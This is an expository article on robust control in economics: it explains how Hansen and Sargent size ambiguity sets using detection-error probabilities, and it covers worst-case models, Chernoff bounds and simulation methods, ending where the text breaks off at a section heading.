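# Calibrating ambiguity sets by detection-error probabilities in robust control

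## The charge of over-caution and the reply from statistical detection

Robust control is a method for making decisions with a model that may be wrong. The decision maker starts from one probability model, the *reference model*, and looks for an action that does tolerably well under a collection of alternatives, the *ambiguity set*. Engineers developed the method from the mid-1970s onwards, after finding that policies which assumed a correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should. The American macroeconomists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics, where the decision maker may be a central bank, an investor or a household.

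They also proposed a way to choose the size of the ambiguity set. It should include only models that the available data could not reliably distinguish from the reference model. They measure this with the *detection-error probability*, the average chance that a statistical test on those data picks the wrong one of two equally likely models.

### The maxmin rule

When a decision maker considers a set of models instead of just one, each action has an expected payoff under every model, and some rule has to reduce these to one number. The *maxmin rule* scores each action by its lowest expected payoff across the models in the set, then chooses the action with the highest score. The statistician Abraham Wald defended it in 1950, in the equivalent form of minimising the largest expected loss. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, recounts that Wald thought it reasonable when a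 prior distribution over the possibilities does not exist or is unknown.

Wald was writing about statistical decisions, and the rule's standing in economics owes more to Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. The paper begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, each black or red, in unknown proportion. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is the colour the player named. People tend not to care which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability for urn B fits this pattern, because if one colour has less than an even chance, the other has more. A set of probabilities can fit it. Someone who thinks the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 40 to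 60 per cent, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, values either bet on urn B at 40 dollars and either bet on urn A at 50.

Gilboa and Schmeidler then proved a general result. If a person's preferences satisfy a handful of conditions, the person ranks every act $f$ as if by the number

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP,$$

where $u$ measures how much the person values each outcome and $C$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Most of the conditions are standard. The distinctive one is uncertainty aversion: a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either, because mixing can hedge.

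The converse of the theorem also holds. Any non-empty, closed, convex set $C$ produces preferences that meet the conditions, whether $C$ is a small set around one distribution or the set of all distributions. The conditions therefore support taking a minimum over some set, but they do not determine how large that set should be.

### How a larger set turns caution into refusal

Suppose that, under the reference model, a ferry has a 60 per cent chance of arriving on time each day, independently of other days. A generous bet pays 120 euros if the ferry is on time and costs 100 if it is late. A thin bet pays 100 euros if the ferry is on time and costs 120 if it is late. If the true chance of an on-time arrival is $q$, the generous bet has an expected payoff of $220q-100$ and the thin one $220q-120$. Declining a bet pays nothing.

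| Ambiguity set for $q$ | Generous bet at its worst | Thin bet at its worst | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% only | +32 | +12 | accept both |
| 50% to 70% | +10 | −10 | accept the generous bet only |
| 40% to 80% | −12 | −32 | refuse both |
| 0% to 100% | −100 | −120 | refuse both |

With the set from 50 to 70 per cent, the decision maker accepts the bet with a margin for error and refuses the one without, which most people would call prudent. With the set from 40 to 80 per cent, the behaviour is stranger. The decision maker refuses both the generous bet and its mirror image, which pays 120 euros if the ferry is late and costs 100 if it is on time. The mirror image's worst expected payoff, when $q$ is 80 per cent, is −56 euros. Yet the two bets together pay exactly 20 euros whatever the ferry does, so under any single probability at least one of them has an expected payoff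 of 10 euros or more. The maxmin decision maker would accept the pair as a package but refuses each bet on its own. With the full set from 0 to 100 per cent, the decision maker refuses every bet that could lose money, however small the possible loss and however large the possible gain.

Only the ambiguity set changed from one row to the next, while the bets and the reference model stayed the same. That change alone moved the decision from accepting every bet to accepting none. Stated precisely, the charge of over-caution is that the maxmin rule takes the ambiguity set as an input but does not specify how large the set should be, so the resulting caution may be arbitrary.

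Two older objections resemble this one. Leonard Savage argued in 1951 that the rule is unduly pessimistic whatever the set, and suggested minimising the largest *regret* instead, meaning the shortfall from the best payoff available in each state. Lars Svensson wrote in 2007 that models at the edge of the set, to which a Bayesian might assign tiny probabilities, can dominate the decision. Barlevy answers Svensson that the decision maker adopted the rule because no probability distribution was available, and that without one nobody can call the worst case unlikely. He adds that a policy that is best in the worst case is often nearly best in neighbouring cases. The first answer is fair within its limits, but it makes the size of the set more important, because without probabilities to reduce the weight on far-fetched models, the only way to limit their influence is to exclude them from the set.

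### A forest with a known edge

Some problems define the set of possible scenarios. Barlevy's example is the "lost in a forest" puzzle, which Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker leaves a straight road, walks one mile into dense woods at a right angle to it, takes a nap, and wakes with no idea which way the road lies. Trees hide the road, so the hiker can find it only by reaching it. The road must touch a circle of radius one mile around the hiker, but it could do so at any point.

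Bellman suggested choosing the path with the shortest guaranteed length. Walking a mile in any direction and then following the one-mile circle around the starting point will find the road after at most $1+2\pi$, or about 7.28, miles. In 1957 John Isbell worked out the best path, which reduces the maximum to about 6.40 miles. Many people find this a sensible way to search. Savage's objection hardly applies here either, since the ideal walk is one mile wherever the road lies, so the path that minimises the longest walk also minimises the largest regret.

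The hiker cannot be too cautious by imagining too many roads, because the situation fixes the circle. Barlevy points out that economics has nothing like this circle. A modeller typically posits a reference model and then admits every alternative within some distance of it. The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*, the expected log likelihood ratio of the alternative to the reference model, taken under the alternative. Other modellers admit any alternative but penalise its distance in proportion to the *robustness parameter* θ, so a small θ means strong caution. Either way, theory does not determine the reference model, the radius or θ. Barlevy calls this "some arbitrariness" and says one way to reduce it is to leave out models that the relevant historical data would easily reject in favour of the reference model.

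### Fearing only what the data could not reject

Hansen and Sargent proposed that remedy. In their view, a decision maker should guard only against models that are hard to distinguish from the reference model with the available data.

In the ferry example, suppose the decision maker has a record of past arrivals and tests whether the chance of punctuality is 60 per cent or 40. The natural test picks whichever figure makes the record more probable. It picks the wrong one about 27 per cent of the time with 10 arrivals on record, and about 2 per cent of the time with 100. Suppose the decision maker then excludes every alternative to 60 per cent for which the error rate is below 10 per cent. After 10 arrivals, the 40 per cent figure stays in the set, and the decision maker refuses both bets. After 100, it is excluded, and the lowest chance of punctuality still in the set is about 47 per cent.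 At that figure the generous bet is worth about +4 and the thin one about −16, so the decision maker takes the generous bet and declines the thin one. The decision maker still has to choose the 10 per cent cut-off, but that choice is about standards of evidence, which people can discuss without first deciding how timid they want to be.

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, apply the same reasoning to Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy. They compute a *worst-case model*, the alternative that harms the central bank most, given a penalty on departures from Ball's model. At a moderate penalty, a test on 147 observations would confuse the two models a quarter of the time. They take this high error rate as a sign that the models are hard to tell apart, and conclude that a central bank could reasonably want protection against misspecification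 of this size.

### The link to rational expectations

Hansen and Sargent chose detection as the boundary because of a debate in macroeconomics. Since the 1970s most macroeconomists had assumed *rational expectations*, the hypothesis that the people in an economic model hold the same probabilities that the model generates. Under this hypothesis, economists could no longer assume that they knew more about the economy than the people they described. Its defenders usually argue that people have a strong incentive to learn from experience and correct beliefs that visibly clash with it, so any gap between belief and fact will eventually close.

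Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, point out that by saying "eventually", the defence implicitly assumes people have an infinite history of observations. Econometricians have only a finite record, so when they test one specification against another they often cannot decide between them, and they doubt their own models as a result. The people inside those models have no doubts at all, so the old inequality returns with the roles reversed. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent remove it by giving the people in the model a finite record too, and therefore doubts of about the same size as an econometrician's.

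On this view, the ambiguity set extends a principle already present in rational expectations. An infinite record would rule out every alternative that observation could expose, while a record of a hundred or two hundred quarters rules out the distant alternatives but leaves the near ones. Fewer remain as the record grows. A macroeconomist who accepts the learning defence of rational expectations will find it hard to reject, in principle, the same argument applied to a finite record.

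This argument justifies excluding models that the data would expose, but not fearing every model that remains. A decision maker might worry about only a few of those. Detection-error probabilities also cannot set a boundary for doubts about errors that no amount of data would reveal, which Hansen and Sargent treat separately. For example, a government may hold false beliefs about the effects of a policy it never tries, and its own experience will never contradict them.

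### How the idea developed

The first paper in this line, Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (1999), did not yet have the boundary. It studies a household that spreads its consumption over time and fears that its model of its own income is wrong. The paper represents this fear as a game against a second player who distorts the income process to hurt the household, and its epigraph is Descartes's supposition of a powerful, malignant being bent on deceiving him. The second player is a computational device, and the household need not believe that such an opponent exists.

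In the paper, fear of a wrong model makes the household save more, and impatience makes it save less. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, an online lecture that rebuilds the paper's results, shows that the two effects cancel exactly along a curve of parameter values, so data on consumption and saving cannot be used to identify how fearful the household is. Asset prices can, because investors who doubt their model demand a higher return for bearing risk. But a modeller who sets the level of fear to match asset prices shows only that some level fits, not that a sensible person would be that afraid. The model is therefore still open to the charge of over-caution, which is why a separate yardstick became necessary.

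Detection-error probabilities gave an independent answer. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, used them to constrain the robustness parameter in a similar economy where people cannot observe part of the state. By then the three had noticed, across several examples, that the extra return investors demand moved closely with the difficulty of telling the reference model from the worst-case model, but they could explain the pattern only informally. Anderson and colleagues supplied the mathematics in 2003 with a bound on the error rate that depends on the same distortion that enters asset prices. They also proposed detection errors as a workable way for applied work to specify the set of distributions, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had left unspecified.

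Hansen and Sargent collected the theory in a book, *Robustness*, usually dated 2008. *Introduction to Robustness* (Hansen and Sargent, 2007) summarizes the book's question as what a decision maker should do if the model cannot be trusted. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) presented detection-error probabilities to central-bank economists as a way to restrict robustness to an empirically plausible amount.

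Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also uses the maxmin rule. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa) calls whatever force picks the worst case "Murphy". Kosoy and Appel answer the charge of over-caution differently. Their agent learns which regularities hold in its surroundings and is pessimistic only about what it has not learned or cannot learn.

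## Computing the worst-case model and how often data would fail to reveal it

In the ferry example, a single number described each alternative to the reference model, so the decision maker could test the alternatives one at a time. A model of an economy has too many alternatives to list, because any change to the distribution of any shock produces another. Hansen and Sargent therefore test only one alternative, the worst-case model. They set a limit on departures from the reference model, find the permitted alternative that does the most harm, and calculate how often a test on $T$ observations would fail to distinguish it from the reference model. If the test would seldom fail, the limit is too loose and they tighten it.

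### A penalty or a hard limit

Let $\pi(\varepsilon)$ be the density that the reference model gives to next period's shock $\varepsilon$, and let $E$ denote expectation under that model. Every alternative that the method allows has a density of the form $g(\varepsilon)\pi(\varepsilon)$, where $g$ is the *likelihood ratio* of the alternative to the reference model. A shock at which $g$ equals 2 is twice as likely under the alternative as under the reference model. The ratio is never negative, and $E[g] = 1$ so that the alternative density integrates to one. The expected value of a quantity $V$ under the alternative is $E[gV]$, and the relative entropy of the alternative with respect to the reference model is $E[g\log g]$.

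Suppose that a planner chooses an action $a$, and that $V_a(\varepsilon)$ is the value of that action once the shock has arrived. In the penalty problem the planner solves

$$\max_a\ \min_g\ \big\{E[gV_a]+\theta\,E[g\log g]\big\}.$$

An alternative with a relative entropy of 0.01 affects this calculation only if it lowers the expected value by more than $0.01\,\theta$. In the constraint problem the planner solves

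$$\max_a\ \min_g\ E[gV_a]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[g\log g]\le\eta,$$

so every alternative within the radius $\eta$ counts in full and everything beyond it counts for nothing.

The constraint problem is a case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, with the set of all models inside the radius as the ambiguity set. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, work out how it relates to the penalty problem. If $P(\theta)$ is the best value in the penalty problem and $K(\eta)$ the best value in the constraint problem, then

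$$K(\eta)=\max_{\theta\ge 0}\ \big[P(\theta)-\theta\eta\big].$$

At the θ that attains this maximum, the relative entropy of the penalised worst-case model equals the limit η, and the penalised and constrained problems have the same solution and the same worst-case model. The two problems can still rank a list of plans differently, because the θ that matches a fixed η changes from plan to plan, as does the size of the set implied by a fixed θ.

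When the problem runs over many periods, the planner adds up the entropy of each period's distortion, discounted at the same rate β as utility. *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences*, a set of slides by Hansen and Sargent (2016), explains that without discounting, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst model would use up the whole entropy budget early, and the planner's caution would fade at later dates.

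In the slides, Hansen and Sargent care more about the constraint problem but find it hard to solve directly. They instead pick a θ, solve the penalty problem, compute the discounted entropy of the resulting worst case, and compare it with η. If the two differ, they try another θ. They prefer η as the basic quantity because it is closely linked to how well data can discriminate between models. A value of θ can't be interpreted without knowing the utility function, the plans under consideration and the reference model.

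### How the worst case tilts the probabilities

The inner minimum has an explicit solution. Suppose the shock has finitely many outcomes, with reference probabilities $\pi_i$ and values $V_i$. The task is to minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(g_iV_i+\theta g_i\log g_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\pi_i g_i=1 .$$

Attach a multiplier $m$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $g_i$ to zero. This gives $V_i+\theta(\log g_i+1)-m=0$, so $\log g_i$ equals $-V_i/\theta$ plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. The constraint fixes the constant, and the worst-case likelihood ratio is

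$$\hat g=\frac{\exp(-V/\theta)}{E[\exp(-V/\theta)]}.$$

The solution $\hat g$ is a minimum because $g\log g$ is convex. It makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, by a factor exponential in how bad or good they are. Substituting $\hat g$ into the penalty problem gives the value $-\theta\log E[\exp(-V/\theta)]$, so the planner can compare actions without searching through models.

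The generous bet on the ferry gains 120 euros if the ferry is punctual and loses 100 if it is late. With value measured in euros, the formula multiplies the odds of punctuality by $\exp(-220/\theta)$. The reference chance of 60 per cent falls to about 55 per cent when θ is 1,000, 49 per cent when θ is 500, and 33 per cent when θ is 200. For the mirror-image bet, which pays out when the ferry is late, a θ of 1,000 raises the chance of punctuality to about 65 per cent. The worst-case model therefore depends on the decision as well as on θ. It also depends on the units, so someone who counted the same payoffs in cents would need a θ a hundred times as large to be equally cautious.

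### Normal shocks and the mean shift

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, apply the method to a household that doubts its model of consumption growth. In the simpler of their two reference models, the logarithm of consumption is a random walk with drift,

$$c_{t+1}=c_t+\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the shocks are independent and standard normal, μ is average growth per quarter and σ its standard deviation. The household values the discounted sum of log consumption, with discount factor β. It has no action to choose, so only the inner minimum remains.

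QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture that rebuilds the paper's results, solves for the worst case in closed form. A shock of size $\varepsilon$ raises log consumption by $\sigma\varepsilon$ in the period when it arrives and in every later period. It therefore raises the household's discounted value by $\sigma\varepsilon(1+\beta+\beta^2+\dots)$, or $\lambda\varepsilon$ with $\lambda=\sigma/(1-\beta)$. The value is linear in the shock, so the worst-case density is proportional to

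$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\lambda\varepsilon}{\theta}\Big)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac12\Big(\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda}{\theta}\Big)^2\Big).$$

This is again a normal density with variance one, but its mean is $-\lambda/\theta$ instead of zero. The *mean shift* is

$$w=-\frac{\sigma}{(1-\beta)\,\theta},$$

and the likelihood ratio becomes $\hat g=\exp(w\varepsilon-\tfrac12w^2)$. The household fears that growth averages $\mu-\sigma|w|$ per quarter instead of μ. It has no extra fear about volatility, about runs of bad quarters or about rare disasters. Those alternatives are inside the ambiguity set too, but for this household a steady loss of growth does more harm for the same entropy.

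The entropy of the shift follows from the definition. Under the worst case, $\varepsilon$ has mean $w$, so the expected value of $\log\hat g=w\varepsilon-\tfrac12w^2$ is $w^2-\tfrac12w^2$, or $\tfrac12w^2$ per period. Discounted over the infinite future, it comes to

$$\eta=\frac{\beta}{2(1-\beta)}\,w^2 .$$

With β at 0.995, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation per quarter uses a discounted entropy of almost exactly one.

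In the penalty problem, the household values its prospects as if growth were $\mu-\tfrac12\sigma|w|$, which is half as far below $\mu$ as growth under the worst-case model. The minimisation adds the entropy penalty back to the value, and this offsets half the loss from lower growth. The constraint problem has the same worst-case model but no penalty term, so the household's value reflects the full loss.

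In the second reference model, which is trend-stationary, consumption fluctuates around a fixed upward trend, and a fraction ρ of each deviation survives into the next quarter. Because shocks fade, each matters less to lifetime value, and the mean shift is $-\sigma/((1-\rho\beta)\theta)$. With ρ at 0.98 and β at 0.995, a given θ produces a shift only a fifth as large as in the random walk. A modeller who used the same θ in both models would unintentionally change the household's caution fivefold. Anderson and colleagues found the same effect in two economies that differed only in whether consumption growth had a slow-moving component. At the same θ, the worst case was further from the reference model in the economy with persistent growth and would be easier to detect in data.

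In general the shift need not be constant. Anderson and colleagues work in continuous time with a state $x$ that has drift μ(x) and is subject to random disturbances through a matrix Λ(x). If $V$ is the value function, the worst case adds $\Lambda(x)w(x)$ to the drift, where

$$w(x)=-\frac1\theta\,\Lambda(x)'\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}.$$

As in the random-walk formula, the shift is larger where the disturbances are stronger or the value is more sensitive to the state, and smaller when θ is larger. If the state can also jump, the worst case multiplies the frequency of a jump from $x$ to $y$ by $\exp((V(x)-V(y))/\theta)$, which makes harmful jumps more frequent and helpful ones rarer.

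### The likelihood-ratio test

Now imagine a statistician with $T$ observations who knows both models and has to decide which one produced the data. The statistician computes the log likelihood ratio

$$\ell=\log\frac{\text{likelihood of the data under the worst-case model}}{\text{likelihood of the data under the reference model}},$$

chooses the worst-case model if ℓ is positive and chooses the reference model if ℓ is negative. The test makes an error when ℓ is above zero although the reference model is true, or below zero although the worst case is true. The detection-error probability $p$ is the average of these two error rates.

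For the random walk, define the growth surprise in quarter $t$ as $u_t=(c_t-c_{t-1}-\mu)/\sigma$. Since the observations are independent, their log likelihood ratios add up:

$$\ell=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(w\,u_t-\frac{w^2}{2}\Big)=w\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t-\frac{w^2T}{2}.$$

Under the reference model the surprises have mean 0 and variance 1, so ℓ is normal with mean $-\tfrac12w^2T$ and variance $w^2T$. The chance that it comes out positive is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $\tfrac12w^2T$ divided by $|w|\sqrt T$, which simplifies to $\tfrac12|w|\sqrt T$. Under the worst case the surprises have mean $w$. The mean of ℓ is then $w^2T-\tfrac12w^2T=+\tfrac12w^2T$, its variance is unchanged, and the chance that it comes out negative is the same as before. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, both error rates, and so their average, are

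$$p=\Phi\!\Big(-\frac{|w|\sqrt T}{2}\Big).$$

A simpler description of the test leads to the same formula. Because $w$ is negative, ℓ is positive exactly when the average surprise is below $w/2$, the midpoint between the two candidate means. The average of $T$ surprises has a standard error of $1/\sqrt T$, so the midpoint is $\tfrac12|w|\sqrt T$ standard errors from either mean. With a shift of 0.1 and 200 quarters of data, that is 0.71 standard errors, and the statistician picks the wrong model 24 per cent of the time. With 800 quarters, it is 1.41 standard errors, and the error rate falls to 8 per cent.

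Once the modeller has chosen an error rate $p$ and a sample length $T$, inverting the formula gives the permitted shift, $|w|=-2\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt T$. The robustness parameter is then $\theta=\sigma/((1-\beta)|w|)$. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 200 observations, for instance, the permitted shift is 0.18. For a fixed error rate, the permitted shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample length, so halving the shift takes four times as much data.

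### The Chernoff bound

The exact formula depends on ℓ being normal. When the shift varies with the state, ℓ usually has no convenient distribution, so Anderson and colleagues use an upper bound that Herman Chernoff proposed in 1952.

They start by writing both error rates as expectations under the reference model. The first is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when ℓ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second is a probability under the worst case, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio $e^\ell$ converts it into an expectation under the reference model: it is the expected value of a variable that equals $e^\ell$ when ℓ is negative and 0 otherwise. Adding the two and halving gives

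$$p=\tfrac12\,E\big[\min(e^{\ell},1)\big].$$

For any α between 0 and 1, the smaller of $s$ and 1 is never more than $s^\alpha$. Replacing the minimum by this smooth function gives $p\le\tfrac12E[e^{\alpha\ell}]$. With a constant mean shift, ℓ is normal and the expectation equals $\exp(-\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)w^2T)$. This is smallest when α is one half, which gives the best bound of the family:

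$$p\ \le\ \tfrac12\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T\,|w|^2}{8}\Big).$$

The number $|w|^2/8$ is the *Chernoff rate*, the speed at which evidence against the wrong model builds up.

When the shift depends on the state, the rate does too. For a model without jumps, the bound becomes

$$p\ \le\ \tfrac12\,E^{\alpha}\!\left[\exp\!\Big(-\int_0^T\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,|w(x_t)|^2\,dt\Big)\right],$$

where $E^\alpha$ is the expectation under a mixed model that adds only the fraction α of the worst-case shift to the drift. Evidence builds up quickly while the state is in regions where the two models disagree strongly, and slowly elsewhere. The expression has the same form as half the price of a bond that pays one unit at date $T$, with the rate of discrimination in place of the interest rate, so modellers can compute it with the tools they use for bond prices. Setting α to one half still gives the fastest rate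 at each instant, but it need not give the tightest bound over the whole sample.

Anderson and colleagues checked the bound in two settings, both with 200 quarters of data. In the first, the shift is constant, so the error rate can be computed exactly. The second is a continuous-time version of Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini's permanent-income model, with consumption habits and two kinds of income, one much more persistent than the other. For this model, they computed the bound numerically, choosing the best α, and estimated the true error rate from 1,000 simulated histories.

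| Mean shift, absolute value | Constant shift: bound | Constant shift: exact $p$ | Permanent income: bound | Permanent income: simulated $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.444 | 0.495 | 0.446 |
| 0.06 | 0.457 | 0.336 | 0.453 | 0.334 |
| 0.10 | 0.389 | 0.240 | 0.372 | 0.231 |
| 0.12 | 0.349 | 0.198 | 0.323 | 0.185 |
| 0.16 | 0.264 | 0.129 | 0.220 | 0.099 |
| 0.20 | 0.184 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 0.054 |
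| 0.30 | 0.053 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.000 |

The bound falls as the exact error probability falls, but it is a poor approximation. It is about 1.6 times the exact probability at a shift of 0.10 and about 2.3 times at 0.20. In the constant case, both decline at the same exponential rate, and the ratio of the bound to the exact probability grows roughly in proportion to $|w|\sqrt T$.

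The bound is useful for theory, but $p$ itself is better for calibration, because a modeller who used the bound instead would be too cautious. Someone aiming for a 10 per cent error rate with 200 observations would set the bound to 0.10 and admit a shift of 0.25, when the correct shift is 0.18. The true error rate at 0.25 is below 4 per cent.

The two settings agree closely for small shifts but differ for large ones. Anderson and colleagues note that in the permanent-income model the size of the shift fluctuates little compared with its level, so a model with a constant shift is a good approximation when the distortion is small. They also explain that the household's spending plan protects it well against temporary losses of income but not lasting ones, so the worst case concentrates on the persistent part of income and makes it more persistent. Under the reference model, the household's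 best forecast of its future marginal utility of consumption is today's level, but under the worst case marginal utility tends to grow exponentially, and the shift grows in proportion to it. A lower θ makes this growth faster, which is a likely reason why large distortions are easier to detect here than in the constant case.

### Estimating the error rate by simulation

Most models used for policy have neither a closed formula for $p$ nor a convenient bound, but a computer can estimate $p$ by carrying out the test many times. Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2009), in *Methods for Robust Control*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describe the procedure for a central bank:

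1. Choose a value of θ and solve the robust problem. The solution consists of a decision rule and a worst-case model.
2. Simulate many histories of length $T$ from the reference model, with the robust decision rule in force. Compute ℓ for each history and record the fraction in which it is positive.
3. Simulate as many histories from the worst-case model, under the same decision rule, and record the fraction in which ℓ is negative.
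4. Average the two fractions to estimate $p$.
5. Repeat for other values of θ until the estimate matches the chosen error rate.

The modeller must supply parameter values for the reference model, a discount factor, the sample length, a starting state and a list of the variables the statistician observes. Any of these can change the answer. The starting state matters whenever the shift depends on the state. In the permanent-income model, for example, Anderson and colleagues had to pick an initial marginal utility of consumption to compute the bound.

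The list of observed variables matters because a statistician who cannot see part of the state must infer it from the other data, and each model implies a different inference. The planner may then doubt both the estimate of the hidden state and the state's law of motion. Hansen and Sargent (2011), in *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time*, used detection calculations to decide how much entropy to attribute to hidden states as the time between observations shrinks to zero.

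Simulation adds noise to the estimated error rates. With 1,000 histories from each model, an error rate near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.009, which translates into an uncertainty of about 4 per cent in the permitted mean shift when $T$ is 200. The noise matters more for small error rates, and at a true $p$ of 0.01 the standard error is more than a fifth of $p$. In the permanent-income column above, the 0.446 at the smallest shift is slightly higher than the exact 0.444 of the constant case, but the difference is well within the simulation error. Using the same random draws for every value of θ gives a smoother curve and makes the search in the last step more reliable, although it does not remove the error.

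For some values of θ, no worst-case model exists. Suppose the value contains a term $-\kappa\varepsilon^2$, where ε is the shock and κ is positive. The exponential tilt then changes the variance of the shock from 1 to $1/(1-2\kappa/\theta)$, which grows without limit as θ falls towards $2\kappa$. Below that point, the imaginary opponent can do harm that exceeds the penalty by an unlimited amount, so the penalty problem has no solution. QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* covers a breakdown point of this kind in the permanent-income model. A search over θ has to stay above the breakdown point, even if the error rate there is still higher than the modeller's target.

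### Exact calculation and the error in the parameters

For the two consumption models, Barillas and colleagues estimated $p$ by simulation. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, points out that the formula $\Phi(-\tfrac12|w|\sqrt T)$ makes this unnecessary. The original procedure used 100,000 or 500,000 histories from each model to obtain a single value of $p$, and a modeller who wants a whole curve has to repeat it for every θ. The exact formula needs one evaluation of the normal distribution function. Okubo credits Edouard Djeutem with the first closed form for these models, in 2014, and supplies a proof that works directly from the likelihood functions. (Okubo puts the reference model on top in the likelihood ratio, so the signs there are the reverse of those used here.)

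The formula also shows that, for a given θ, a higher σ lowers $p$. When shocks are larger, the household has more to lose from each one, so the worst case shifts the mean by more standard deviations, the unit in which $w$ is measured. The models are then easier to tell apart, even though more noise would make a fixed shift in the mean harder to detect.

Okubo also computes how much of the uncertainty in $p$ comes from the estimated parameters of the reference model. Barillas and colleagues fitted both models to 235 quarters of American consumption. At the values of θ they needed to match asset prices, Okubo finds that $p$ is 0.030 for the random walk, with a standard error of 0.005, and 0.028 for the trend-stationary model, with a standard error of 0.049, which is larger than the estimate itself. The likely cause is uncertainty about ρ, the share of a deviation that survives from one quarter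 to the next, which is estimated at 0.98 with a standard error of 0.01. With the same θ, $p$ would be about 0.086 if ρ were 0.97 and less than 0.001 if ρ were 0.99. Okubo's method uses a linear approximation to the effect of such errors, which cannot be accurate over so wide a range, but uncertainty about ρ still matters far more than any simulation noise for the trend-stationary model. A calibration that fixes $p$ and solves for θ has the same problem, since the resulting θ depends on an estimate of ρ that may be wrong.

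Okubo's note also gives a formula for consumption growth with a slow-moving component, but it is less reliable. It contains an extra factor because the derivation uses the same value of last period's shock under both models. In that economy a single shock drives both consumption and its slow-moving component, so someone who knows the starting state can recover every shock from the consumption data and test whether the shocks have mean 0 or mean $w$. The simple formula then holds without the extra factor.

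### Models that differ in variance

The worst cases so far change the mean of the shocks but not their variance. In continuous time, this restriction follows from the theory of detection. Suppose that a statistician records a randomly moving quantity $n$ times over a single quarter. The squared changes between records give an estimate of the variance with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The error is 1 per cent with 20,000 records and disappears with a continuous record, so the statistician could detect a different variance within any interval, however short. More frequent records do not improve the estimate of the mean; that requires a longer span of time, because the best estimate of average growth uses only the first and last values.

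Such an alternative has infinite relative entropy in continuous time, so any finite limit or penalty excludes it. Hansen and colleagues show that finite entropy allows only changes in the drift. They also point out that these changes can persist forever without being detectable with certainty from any finite record, so the decision maker can continue to fear them.

Actual data come at intervals, and the argument is much weaker when the intervals are long. With 200 quarterly observations, the relative error in a variance is about 10 per cent, so a model with shocks 10 per cent more variable than the reference model would be quite hard to reject. Existing methods for computing detection errors did not allow for differences in variance, and Dennis and colleagues extended them to do so. They compare a central bank that sets its interest rate after seeing the current shocks with one that sets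 it beforehand. In the first case, the worst-case model distorts only the means of the shocks. In the second, the bank also has doubts about the current state of the economy, and the worst-case model distorts both the means and the covariances. The log likelihood ratio then needs an extra term for the difference in covariances between the two models.

Dennis and colleagues tried both versions on a standard model of inflation and output, with an error rate of 0.2, a sample of 200 periods and 1,000 simulations. The calibrated θ was 33.3 when only means could change and 20.9 when covariances could change too. The effect of caution on losses differed far more. When the reference model was correct, the bank that guarded only against distorted means had a loss 49 per cent higher than under the best policy without robustness. The loss was 2.1 per cent higher for the bank that also guarded against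 distorted covariances. Dennis and colleagues attribute most of the gap to expectations of future shifts in household preferences, which distorted means affect but distorted variances do not. The same error rate can therefore lead to a large or a very small increase in loss, depending on how the model works and when the bank sees the shocks.

When entropy is discounted, some models within the entropy limit are easier to detect than the worst case. This means $p$ is not quite a lower bound on the error rate for every model within the limit, although Dennis and colleagues describe it as one, on the ground that the worst case uses up the whole limit and other models are no easier to detect. In the random walk with β at 0.995, a worst-case shift of 0.20 in every quarter gives a $p$ of 7.9 per cent for a sample of 200 quarters. A different model could use the same discounted entropy entirely within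 those 200 quarters and follow the reference model afterwards. Its shift during the sample would be about 0.25, and the test would confuse it with the reference model only 3.8 per cent of the time. This model is also in the ambiguity set, but it is not the worst case because it does less harm to the household than the permanent shift.

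## Choosing the length of data and the acceptable error rate

When the worst case is a constant mean shift, its permitted size depends only on the error rate $p$ and the sample length $T$ that the modeller chooses. If $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$, for example 1.28 when $p$ is 0.10, the permitted shift is

$$|w|=\frac{2z}{\sqrt T}.$$

| Error rate $p$ | Shift, $T=100$ | Shift, $T=235$ | Shift, $T=1{,}000$ | Distance from the reference mean, in standard errors |
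|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.329 | 0.215 | 0.104 | 3.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.256 | 0.167 | 0.081 | 2.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.168 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 1.68 |

Extra data reduce the shift slowly. Halving the one that 235 quarters permit would take 940 quarters, which is 235 years.

### What an error rate means in standard errors

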